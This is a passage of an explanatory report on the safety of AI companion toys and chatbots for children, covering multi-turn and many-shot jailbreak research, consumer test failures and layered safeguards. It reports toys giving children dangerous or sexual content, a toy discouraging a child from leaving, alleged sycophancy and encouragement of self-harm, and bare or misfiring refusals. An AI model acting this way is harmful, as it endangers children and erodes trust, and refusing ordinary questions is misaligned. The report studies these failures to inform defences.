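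Chen and colleagues' safe example reduced the success rate of two gradual methods to 0.0% against all four models in their main tests. A result this uniform needs replication, especially since the attackers had no chance to adapt. Still, it suggests that text near the end of the context can counteract both a gradual build-up and a large number of examples.

### Conversation or repeated attempts?

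It is hard to say how often gradual attacks work, because their success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and who judges the result. Zhang and colleagues ran five published methods on 159 harmful requests. They tested each method as originally designed, with up to 50 messages to the model, and also under shared limits of ten messages, three retries per turn and no fresh starts. The tighter limits cut success rates by up to 36 percentage points for some methods but hardly affected others.

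The judge mattered even more. Requiring three LLM judges to agree that an attack had succeeded, instead of relying on each method's own judge, lowered success by up to 69 points. The results of one method against GPT-5 show how much the two choices can change together:

| Limits on attempts | Method's own judge | All three judges agree |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 81% | 21% |
| Tighter limits | 46% | 11% |

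The same method could therefore appear to break GPT-5 most of the time or only occasionally. The stricter figure may be too low, because requiring three judges to agree also excludes some real failures. Any success rate quoted for a gradual attack should include the number of attempts and the judge used.

A sceptic could argue that gradual attacks don't need a conversation at all and succeed mainly by trying again. Repeated chances alone could likewise explain the whole rise in unsafe dialogues in CompanionEval. The large drops under tighter limits support this view for some methods.

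Other evidence suggests that the conversation itself contributes to an attack's success. One of the five methods did about as well under the tighter limits, with changes between −3 and +5 points. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared them with single-message attacks that had the same harmful aims and found that the multi-turn attacks exposed more failures when each got one attempt.

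Neither result settles how much repetition matters. The tighter limits still allowed ten messages, enough for repeated attempts. The single messages in *MultiBreak* came from one method, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. A single conversation also gives the attacker several messages. A fair test would compare one ten-message conversation with ten separate messages, written by equally skilled attackers and scored by the same judge. Until then, the most reasonable view is that repetition explains much of the highest success rates, but probably not all of them.

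### A child who attacks nothing

Ella can't carry out a many-shot jailbreak. The basic version requires inserting invented replies into the conversation, which consumer apps such as ChatGPT didn't allow, according to Anil and colleagues. But Barnaby's own replies appear where the invented ones would, so a lapse in one of them could also act as an example of how he talks.

Researchers have tested part of this chain. Inserted examples change later answers in many models, and both harmless and harmful patterns spread. It is conjecture that a companion's own lapses have a similar effect during a child's conversation. Serious lapses are unlikely to do so because they would be too rare. Barnaby would need about 80 minutes to produce 128 replies, and if 1% of them were unsafe, only one or two would be bad examples and the rest would be safe ones. If a toy sends its model only the last 12 messages,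 as ToyTalk does, at most six of them would be the toy's own replies.

The idea is more plausible for things a companion does often, such as claiming to have feelings or promising to be there forever. General models are probably trained much less against these replies than against explaining how to make a weapon. In the power law, such replies would have a lower C. If C were 2 instead of 8, four examples would give the 37% chance that previously took 64.

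Models also seem to pick up a tone from examples faster than a willingness to give forbidden information. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, before the extra training, 42% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to harmless questions were inappropriate after four examples of insults. Four examples of harmful answers had almost no effect, with 4% to 7% of replies inappropriate compared with 5% to 8% without examples. Affection is very different from insults, but both are ways of talking to someone, so a companion's intimacy may build on itself more easily than its willingness to describe violence. The experiments didn't test this directly.

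The examples might not even have to be unsafe. Ella tells Barnaby that she has made Tom a birthday card, and he promises to keep it secret. He makes the same promise about her den behind the shed and about a biscuit she took. Then she tells him about the stranger who wants a photo. No sensible filter would have blocked the earlier promises, but together they are three examples of Barnaby agreeing to keep a secret. Narrow examples have been found not to carry over to a new topic, but that may offer little protection here, because the last request is also about a secret.

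Barnaby's maker could test this by giving the model the same message about the photo after three conversations. In the first, Ella tells Barnaby her secrets and he makes the promises. In the second, she tells him the same secrets but he replies without promising anything. The third is about foxes. If the reply about the photo is less safe only after the promises, Barnaby's own words are the cause. If it is equally unsafe after both conversations about secrets, what Ella said is the more likely cause.

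Good examples could spread in the same way, and so could unhelpful ones. Bare refusals became more common in Arif and colleagues' tests of Llama models, perhaps because each refusal acted as an example for the next. If so, a toy that turns a child down kindly the first time would be more likely to keep responding kindly.

Ella's questions can also resemble a gradual attack by accident. Each one comes from ordinary curiosity, but the answers together can put her in danger. She asks what foxes eat, and Barnaby mentions berries. She then asks whether the red ones by the gate are berries, whether foxes like them, and what they taste like. If Barnaby replies that they are probably sweet, she may go and try one.

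There is only partial evidence that such questions weaken a model's safety. Tests with deliberate attackers show that harmless-looking steps can lead to an unsafe answer. In Mock and colleagues' study, a simulated teenager gradually got a PTSD diagnosis, but the teenager was pressing for one. The declines in Arif and colleagues' tests may only reflect harder questions. The idea that undirected curiosity has the same effect is still conjecture.

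Curiosity also poses a different problem for safeguards. A guard model that read the whole conversation might detect that the cousin was working towards a bloody story, but Ella's questions about berries have no hidden purpose. To catch the dangerous answer, the model would have to assess what a seven-year-old might do after hearing it.

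## Failures in toys and companion apps on sale

Consumer groups test AI toys by buying them and talking to them. This checks the whole product, including the filters and age settings that most laboratory studies leave out. But testers hear only the final reply and can't read the system prompt or remove the persona from it, so they often can't tell which part of a toy failed.

### PIRG's 2025 test

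US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, has published a toy safety report every year for four decades and first included toys with chatbots in 2025. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe how they bought four. One couldn't hold an internet connection. The others were Curio's Grok (a stuffed rocket, unrelated to the AI model of that name), a small robot called Miko 3, and FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma. The researchers set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, while Kumma had no age setting. They asked about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation, and again in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour:

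| Toy | Early in a conversation | In longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Kept to its limits, for example on weapons |
| Miko 3 | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Remembered a few messages at most, so it couldn't really have one |
| Kumma | Gave some information, then changed the subject | Discussed sexually explicit topics in detail |

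One conversation with Kumma went from Peppa Pig to date ideas before the researcher raised a sexual topic. Kumma then brought up sexual themes the researcher hadn't mentioned and asked which ones sounded fun. In a longer conversation, the researcher built some questions from phrases Kumma had introduced. This looks much like the process conjectured in the jailbreak research, in which a companion's own replies become examples for its later ones.

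The test can't confirm it, though, because in the long conversations the researcher also asked more mature questions and asked them more persistently, so length, pressure and the number of chances to fail all increased together. Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. They worry that a child might repeat one word heard at school and the bear would continue the topic on its own.

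Miko 3 forgot almost everything it was told. When a researcher said that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked what it was, the robot couldn't tell him. Such a short memory makes it a worse companion, but also leaves very little earlier conversation that could weaken its safety. Miko 3 differs from Kumma in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that a short memory makes a toy safer.

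### A kind bear explains matches

Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes in the same reply advised asking an adult. In one test it explained step by step how to light a match, called the researcher "little buddy", compared blowing out the flame to blowing out a birthday candle, and ended by offering to talk about fireflies.

Kumma stayed in character throughout that reply, so a maker that checked only whether the bear still sounded kind and careful would have passed it. The fault must lie elsewhere. The instructions may not have mentioned matches, the model may not have followed them, or there may have been no filter to catch the answer.

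The choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation. Kumma gave the locations of dangerous objects while running on its default model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The match instructions came from a Mistral model that buyers could select instead. An outsider could have tested the effect of the model by having the same conversations with Kumma on each one available. If only one model failed, that model would be the most likely cause, whereas failures on all of them would suggest a problem with FoloToy's instructions or a missing filter. The published examples use different questions for different models, so they don't show which explanation is right.

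OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that its policies require developers to keep minors safe, and that it gives developers some tools to detect harmful content. It is unknown whether FoloToy used those tools. OpenAI also confirmed that it doesn't allow anyone under 13 to use its models. That rule is hard to reconcile with letting toy companies build on the models.

The day after the report came out, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Combs (2025) reported that FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and made changes after an internal safety audit. The bear was back on sale by the end of the month. When PIRG tested it again in December, it no longer explained matches or sexual kinks.

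### One toy improved and another didn't

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and two failed badly. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the GoLabs AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny both talked explicitly about sex and explained where in a home to look for hazards such as knives. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Both toys' safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

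The word "filters" may be imprecise here. A separate guard model that checked each reply in isolation should have worked as well in the fortieth minute as in the first, unless the replies became harder to judge. A decline over the conversation fits better with safety that came from the model and its instructions. But PIRG tested the toys from the outside, and neither toy's maker has published how its safeguards work.

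Alilo's bunny had already failed PIRG's tests in 2025. The company, which markets the toy for children as young as three, told NBC News in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. A year later, PIRG concluded that any changes Alilo had made were not enough.

Kumma did much better in 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones, so a toy's safety doesn't have to break down as a child keeps talking. It would be useful to know how FoloToy achieved this. The cutoffs suggest a filter, since a gentle bear persona would be more likely to change the subject, but a better prompt or a newer model could also explain them.

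Two failures out of seven can't be used to estimate the failure rate for the whole market, because PIRG chose the toys and child safety groups counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site alone. Many of those listings contradicted themselves on age, promoting a toy for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny for ages three and up could connect to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13.

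NBC News found another kind of failure in a plush cat, the Contixo AI Pixie-Paw. Its maker advertised "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" for children aged three and up. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that the cat described massacres and sexual violence in graphic detail when testers asked about history. Its account of the atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar would be appropriate in an answer to an adult. Most likely, the underlying model answered as it normally would, and nothing in the cat's instructions or filters stopped it.

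### What the shops did

*AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reported that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys PIRG flagged. Walmart, Target and Macy's also agreed to stop selling the Contixo cat. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe.

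By early December Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands, including Miko, Curio, Alilo and GoLabs, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon said it requires brands to get approval before selling AI toys and to meet extra safety and privacy requirements (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). Fairplay complained that it was unclear how this approval would work. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, noted that eBay had not taken similar action. eBay said only that it continually evaluates its policies and complies with the law.

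A toy's removal is poor evidence that its conversations were unsafe. Curio was on Fairplay's list, although its rocket had stayed within its limits on mature topics in 2025. PIRG's published complaint about the rocket in 2026 was that it listened to nearby conversations whenever it was switched on, a privacy problem unrelated to its persona.

### Safeguards that misfire

A safeguard can also fail by triggering when it shouldn't. In a BBC test in November 2026, a toy answered a question about sex with a crisis reply about self-harm. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a toy that told its user, "I can't help with killing you". Both replies read like stock responses to a danger that wasn't there. A classifier may have misclassified the question, or the model may have misapplied a crisis instruction. Either way, a child who asked an awkward but ordinary question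 would hear about self-harm or killing from the toy.

A count of blocked conversations would include such replies as successes. These replies matter especially for young children, who can't tell that a safety system has made a mistake and may conclude they have done something terrible.

Speech recognition errors can also cause failures. Miko 3 sometimes misheard its own name as "CS GO", a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. When a researcher asked it to dance, it explained how players taunt each other in the game, even with the age set to five. The language model presumably received a question about the game and answered it sensibly, so neither its training nor Miko's character was the main problem.

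A British case is harder to classify. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported that a toy repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony, and that 52 MPs and peers wanted such toys off sale until proven safe. A toy with no language model could have done the same if it had a feature that echoes what people say, but if the model composed the reply, it failed to detect an obvious danger.

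### When the character works as designed

Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) covers three toys, Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, and rates the overall risk "Unacceptable". All three had guardrails for sensitive topics, yet Common Sense Media judged 27% of the replies in its tests inappropriate for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe roleplay. That percentage depends on what the testers asked, so children may hear inappropriate replies more or less often in ordinary use.

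The report also objects to features that work as intended. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) describes how the toys may remember past conversations, ask children about their daily lives and tell children that they love them. The makers of Bondu and Miko 3 did not respond to Education Week.

In 2025, a PIRG researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he left, and it answered that it "would feel very sad". When he said he wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. Miko also rewards daily use with virtual gems, and its screen sometimes suggests content that requires a paid subscription. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company meant the video to keep children from leaving.

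Miko sells its robot as a child's "new best friend", so a reply like "You mean a lot to me" fits the product. A filter for dangerous content would let it through, and a model that followed its character more faithfully might say it more often. If this is a failure, it comes from Miko's choice of what to sell. A toy's record on dangerous topics is also a poor guide to how it handles friendship. Kumma had the worst record on sexual content in 2025, but when a researcher had to go, it said that was fine and that it would be there later.

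General chatbots also handle obvious risks better than subtle ones. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude and others. It found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still judged them unsafe for teenagers who need emotional support because they couldn't deal with the full range of mental health conditions. Chatbots also often missed indirect signs of suicide risk in the clinicians' tests with simulated teenagers.

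Two of the companies replied that the assessment ignored protective features of their platforms. Meta also told Education Week (2025) that the tests came before important updates. That objection is fair because companies can change these products at any time. But after two toys failed in 2025, the fix announced for Kumma worked and the one for Alilo didn't, so an announced fix needs a new test.

### OpenAI on long conversations

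In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. The same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT.

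OpenAI's admission is about degradation itself, not just more chances to fail, and it covers ChatGPT in general. The statement refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming Raine, so OpenAI did not concede that degradation occurred in his case.

According to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Raine did. The count doesn't show how many of those replies were unsafe, because it would also include messages urging him to call a suicide hotline.

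OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to steer people towards help, and separate classifiers blocked some replies that broke the rules, so its safety didn't rest on a character like Barnaby. In its statement, OpenAI admitted that the training could degrade over a long conversation and that the classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Many toy makers rely on the same kind of model and add only a prompt. If OpenAI's trained safeguards can weaken, a prompt describing a careful bear is unlikely to hold up better.

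The Decoder reported that a later update to GPT-5 made it more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, by OpenAI's own measure. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the conversations were or what counted as reliable. OpenAI (2025) set out plans to predict whether a user is under 18, so that protection would no longer depend on users giving their real age. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further work on risks that emerge gradually, since, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern.

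These changes address the right problem, but recent OpenAI models still failed some safety criteria in the 2026 tests with simulated teenagers.

### What the lawsuits can establish

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that he had become dependent on one of its characters. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict on whether the character, the underlying model or the lack of age checks was to blame. There is some independent evidence about the app. Murray and colleagues mention that PIRG saw safeguards weaken in long conversations with its "therapist" characters.

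On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer, and that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged users to harm themselves or others. The states want courts to order changes to the product and impose penalties.

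According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built protections for young users "that many other AI products lack" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model behaviour. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI had also denied that it tries to hold people's attention, but The Decoder mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

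The states mainly target ChatGPT's default character, which comes from training, and the commercial reasons for making it so agreeable. The suits therefore provide little evidence about safety that a toy company adds with a prompt. They could still produce better evidence than any outside test. If they reach discovery, the states could request complete conversations, the instructions the model received and the record of what the classifiers flagged. With all three, an expert could see whether a bad reply got past a filter that should have caught it or whether no filter was checking for it.

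## Safeguards that do not depend on the persona

When Ella asks Barnaby to promise not to tell anyone about the stranger, the model that writes his reply has a long, affectionate conversation in its context and an instruction to be her best friend. A safeguard helps only if neither of these sways it. It needs its own instructions, with no character to play, and it should assess the conversation as evidence rather than try to continue the friendship. The people who run it also shouldn't lose out when it interrupts, because a team whose bonus depends on how long children talk to the bear has a reason to loosen any filter that cuts conversations short.

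Few safeguards are fully independent in this sense. For example, a guard model has to read at least part of the conversation. Activation capping and an appended safe example strengthen the model that plays Barnaby, but neither adds a second check on what it writes.

### What a second layer is worth

If 50 of 1,000 conversations (5%) each contain an unsafe reply, a guard model that catches 90% of those replies stops 45, leaving 5 conversations (0.5%) in which the unsafe reply gets through. This holds only if the guard catches 90% of the unsafe replies that this companion produces, which may be very different from the ones in the guard's test set.

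For example, a guard might catch 95% of blatant failures, such as instructions for lighting a match, but only 45% of subtle ones, such as a promise to be there forever. On a test set that is 90% blatant, it scores 90%. But Barnaby's training and prompt already prevent most blatant failures, so his 50 unsafe replies might be mostly subtle:

| Type of failure | Unsafe replies | Caught | Get through |
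|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Subtle | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 50 | 27.5 | 22.5 |

Now 2.25% of conversations get through, four and a half times the first estimate, although the guard is the same. If the guard missed every conversation that Barnaby got wrong, the figure would be 5%.

Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed on the same cases, they would all fail one time in ten, and nine of them would be redundant.

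*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people recommend layers of safeguards much more often than they measure what each layer adds. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for checks on the actions of AI agents. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A fixed set of rules combined with one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. The rules only match patterns in text, so it makes sense that they fail on different cases from a language model. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and a companion's failures are less clear-cut than a deleted database. Still, a toy maker that already has one guard model may gain more from a simple clock-based limit than from a second guard model.

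### One message or the whole dialogue

A guard model can check each exchange alone or follow the whole session. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) explains this distinction in detail. A guard that checks each exchange alone takes little compute, and half an hour of friendly talk can't influence it, but it misses any danger that depends on earlier messages.

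A guard also needs to detect what is dangerous for a child. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's general guard model, on 65 unsafe requests that a student might make. The three versions caught only 48% to 51% of them. Most of the requests were about cheating, which a general safety policy may not cover, so this small test mainly shows that makers can't assume a general guard will detect their product's risks.

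A safeguard that reads the whole dialogue can work well in long conversations. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes Sword Health's system, in which a classifier reads each message along with all the earlier turns. If it flags a risk of harm, a second model checks whether the risk is real or something else, such as a figure of speech. If the risk is real, the software gives the chat model a crisis protocol to follow. In 662 simulated conversations, the system detected 92% of the risky ones, with no significant decline in conversations of 19 turns or more.

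The guard also flagged 15% of the safe conversations. Because real danger is rare, false alarms could far outnumber correct ones. If 10 in 1,000 conversations were risky, a guard with these error rates would catch about 9 of them and raise false alarms in about 149 others, so roughly 94% of its alarms would be false. The test's conversations came from mental health posts, and talk about foxes would probably set off fewer alarms. But a parent who gets even a few false alarms may start ignoring the guard's alarms.

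*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a guard that receives a profile of the teenager as well as the dialogue. The guard compares both with a list of 36 risks, then rewords a risky request and adds advice before the chat model answers. Across nine models and 276 three-turn dialogues, the guard reduced harmful replies from 17.1% to 5.3%. Without the guard, harmful replies rose from 9.7% at the first turn to 23.2% at the third. The dialogues were designed to start innocently and introduce the risk at the second turn, so this rise isn't evidence of degradation.

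The profile covers the child's school results, family life, personality and current mood. In a test on one model, removing the profile raised the rate of harmful replies from 5.3% to 6.6% overall, and from 3.9% to 7.6% at the third turn. A maker would have to decide whether that benefit justifies keeping a psychological file on a child.

Both systems only add text to the chat model's context, so the model still writes the final reply. Although detection is separate from the persona, the response still depends on it, and a model that has stopped following its safety instructions might not follow the added ones either. A guard that checks the finished reply and can withhold it doesn't have this weakness.

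### CompanionGuard

CompanionGuard checks finished replies. Liao and colleagues trained it on the failures from CompanionEval, their test of AI companions. From each failed dialogue, they made an unsafe example that ended with the first unsafe reply and a safe example that ended one reply earlier. If Barnaby comforted Ella at turn three and promised secrecy at turn four, the two examples would differ only in the last exchange. A version trained on whole dialogues wrongly flagged 46% of safe examples, compared with 27% for the version trained on these pairs.

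CompanionGuard scored a macro-F1 of 68.31 on examples it hadn't seen in training. OpenAI's general guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, scored 37.36 when given a written policy covering the same harms.

F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of a guard's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a test contains 100 manipulative replies, and the guard labels 50 replies as manipulative and is right about 40, its precision is 80% (40 of 50), its recall is 40% (40 of 100) and its F1, which combines the two, is 53 out of 100. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over all the classes, here 13 kinds of harm plus "safe". Each class counts equally, so a guard can't get a high score by catching only the most common harm.

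CompanionGuard's published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it missed about 138 of 528 unsafe examples, or 26%. Its macro-F1 of 68 is not the percentage of unsafe replies it catches. If 5% of conversations contained an unsafe reply, one would get through in about 1.3% of all conversations, rather than the 0.5% in the first calculation.

Macro-F1 also penalises a guard that catches a manipulative reply but labels it "control", even though the wrong label makes the child no less safe. When the guards only have to judge whether a reply is safe, CompanionGuard's lead over OpenAI's guard shrinks to 19 points. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than CompanionGuard on that task without special training, so CompanionGuard's main advantages are that it identifies the type of harm and is small enough to run cheaply.

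CompanionGuard was weakest on some harms specific to relationships. Its F1 was 46 for manipulation, which includes emotional blackmail, and 24 for disregard, which includes dismissing a user's feelings. On two collections of real companion chats, its macro-F1 fell to 19 and 42, so a maker would need to test it on conversations from its own product.

False alarms would be a problem too. If the guard blocked 27% of Barnaby's safe replies, Ella would lose about five in a 20-turn conversation. She would probably lose fewer, because all the safe examples in the test came from just before a failure, where the decision is hardest.

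### Rewriting a reply instead of blocking it

Blocking a bad reply can leave a child with a bare refusal when she needs help. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for teenagers, rewrites the reply instead. It first classifies the request into one of five areas, such as self-harm or substance use. If the reply is unsafe or a refusal, a language model rewrites it under rules for that area. For self-harm, it removes any details of methods and adds sympathy and encouragement to seek help.

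The researchers ran 513 prompts through four models. Of the 2,052 replies, 237 were refusals and 25 were unsafe. Rewriting only the refusals and unsafe replies turned 68% of them into safe replies that didn't refuse. Rewriting every reply left 9.1% of all replies as refusals, compared with 3.8% for targeted rewriting, and made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more often than before.

These results probably understate the remaining danger. An and colleagues used Llama Guard to identify unsafe replies, so the figures omit any harm it can't detect. They also count every refusal as a failure, even when the request should be refused. The test used single prompts, so it is unknown how well rewriting works late in a long conversation.

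When Tan and colleagues replaced their guard's tailored rewording with a fixed safety template, harmful replies fell slightly further, from 5.3% to 4.5%. But the share of replies with the top score, which required both a clear rejection of the harmful idea and constructive advice, also fell, from 22% to 13%. For Barnaby, a fixed reply might be best for the few most serious situations, where someone who knows children can check the wording in advance, and rewriting might be better for the rest.

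### Limits on time, memory and content

A time limit ends the conversation, while a fresh start clears the context and lets the child carry on. The difference matters because only a time limit reduces the number of replies. The table shows the chance of at least one unsafe reply in an evening, treating replies as independent:

| Rule | 1% of replies unsafe throughout | 1% unsafe, rising to 3% after 40 replies |
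|---|---|---|
| 100 replies, no limit | 63% | 89% |
| 100 replies, context cleared every 40 | 63% | 63% |
| Stop after 40 replies | 33% | 33% |

The case for a time limit is stronger over short conversations like those in CompanionEval, where repeated chances to fail could alone explain the rise in failures.

The off-limits hours that parents can set for ChatGPT are one such time limit. According to The Decoder, teenagers can't change them. Teenagers also can't get around them by persuading the model in the chat, because the model doesn't control the hours.

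But a strict limit could cut Ella off just as she starts to talk about the stranger. In interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents and child development experts preferred soft stops to abrupt refusals. Barnaby could finish the topic, suggest finding a grown-up and then say goodnight.

Switching off stored memory, which some new chatbot laws require, keeps a companion from using months of notes to become more intimate with a child, but it also hides patterns. The experts in those interviews judged risk by what happened over time, such as repeated references to self-harm, while parents tended to react to a single worrying message. A companion that starts afresh each night can't detect that Ella has been sad all week. A maker could keep a short record of warning signs that only the guard reads, which wouldn't make Barnaby more intimate, but the company would still be storing sensitive information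 about a child.

For the youngest children, the maker can restrict the model to choosing from approved recordings. When a child asks for the fox story, the model picks a number from 1 to 50 and the toy plays that recording. Even if the conversation has pushed the model far from its intended character, the worst it can do is play an approved recording at the wrong time. However, the toy can tell a version in which the fox gets lost only if someone has written and recorded it. The toy also needs an approved answer for a child who mentions a stranger, and something still has to recognise when to play it.

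### Handing over to a person

Sometimes even the safest reply isn't enough, because a person needs to act. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a process for linked teenage accounts in which software flags possible self-harm, trained reviewers look for signs of acute distress, and a parent may then get an alert. OpenAI accepts some false alerts because it considers them better than staying silent (*Introducing parental controls*). The Decoder adds that the case can go to the police or emergency services if no parent responds.

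These systems are new and have gaps. Meta announced in July 2026 that it would alert parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, but only if the parents use Instagram's supervision tools. Schenck (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that, in November 2026, Google's Gemini filtered its replies to children but couldn't alert parents, although Google appeared to be building that feature.

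Handover also reduces privacy. OpenAI's process lets its staff read part of a conversation, and some of it could reach the parents, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*. In Yu and colleagues' interviews, parents wanted to hear about a wide range of topics, including sex, drugs and bullying, while experts favoured alerts only in a crisis. The experts' caution fits earlier research in which excessive surveillance damaged children's trust in their parents. A teenager who expects their parents to be told everything may stop confiding in the chatbot and still not confide in anyone else. Sometimes a parent is the source of the danger, so a handover system needs another adult or a crisis service to contact.

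### Whether better models make these layers unnecessary

There is a good case for spending the money on a better model rather than a guard. In CompanionEval, the average share of unsafe dialogues ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Switching from the worst model to the best would remove about 91% of unsafe dialogues, whereas CompanionGuard caught only 74% of unsafe examples. A better model also avoids a guard's false alarms. OpenAI said its reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025), and models have improved a lot since then.

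An outer layer of protection can be weaker than the chat model itself. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 user conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that has a separate classifier for suicide and self-harm. Clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed, and in 77 of them the chat model had offered crisis resources. The classifier missed one user's messages because they referred to self-harm only through an invented code of shapes and colours. The 80 cases include only those that an LLM judge had flagged first, and several of the paper's authors work for the company that makes Ash.

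The same result also supports using both layers, because they miss different cases, as the multiplication requires. Areias and colleagues found that their system raised the share of appropriate crisis responses from 28% to 88% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The weaker model gained 60 points and the stronger one 26. Many toys run on small models, so they are likely to need outer layers most.

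Some failures also don't depend on how well a developer trained the model. A software fault can drop Barnaby's prompt, or his maker can switch to a cheaper model. A clock and a list of approved stories would still work in either case. Even a well-trained model can't contact Ella's mother unless someone builds a way for it to do so.

These safeguards still require trust in the company that runs them. Child safety experts told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before such products are excused from scrutiny. A company that trains the model, sets the guard's threshold and profits from longer conversations can weaken all of its safeguards with one business decision, even if they are technically independent.

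For most makers, switching to a safer model is probably the best first step. But as the model improves, its remaining failures are likely to be subtle, and guard models tend to miss subtle failures too. Adding another guard model would then help less than limiting how long the toy talks, what it can say and how much it acts like a friend.

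## What children's design codes expect

A design code is a set of standards for how companies must design digital services that children use. It gives companies duties concerning features, default settings and risk assessment, so it covers decisions a toy's maker takes before any child switches the toy on, such as how long it talks, what it remembers and how much it acts like a friend. A content rule instead forbids certain material. Barnaby would break a content rule if he told Ella a pornographic story. If his maker had him remember everything Ella confided, turned that memory on by default and never considered how it might affect a seven-year-old, the maker could be responsible under a design code even if every sentence Barnaby spoke was harmless and broke no content rule.

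### The British code

The code that other countries have watched most closely is *Age appropriate design* (2022), usually called the Children's Code. Section 123 of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), to write it. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt.

The code explains how data protection law applies to services that children use. It isn't a separate law, but the ICO and the courts must take it into account, and a company that ignores it will find it harder to show that it uses children's data fairly. Serious breaches of the underlying law can bring fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

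The code applies to online services that handle personal data and that under-18s in the UK are more likely than not to use, even if the company intends them for adults. A general chatbot with many teenage users would therefore qualify, and so would Barnaby. One of the code's examples is a talking teddy bear that sends recordings of a child to the company's servers to personalise its responses. A toy company can't avoid its duties by licensing the online part from someone else, because it has to make sure that its suppliers comply too.

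The code does not cover every companion. It excludes services that specifically offer counselling, although it covers general wellbeing apps. It also excludes toys that never connect to the internet and keep all personal data on the device. If Barnaby ran a small model entirely inside the bear, Ella's privacy would be better protected, but the code would no longer apply to him, and he could still give her dangerous advice.

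### The standards that bear on a companion

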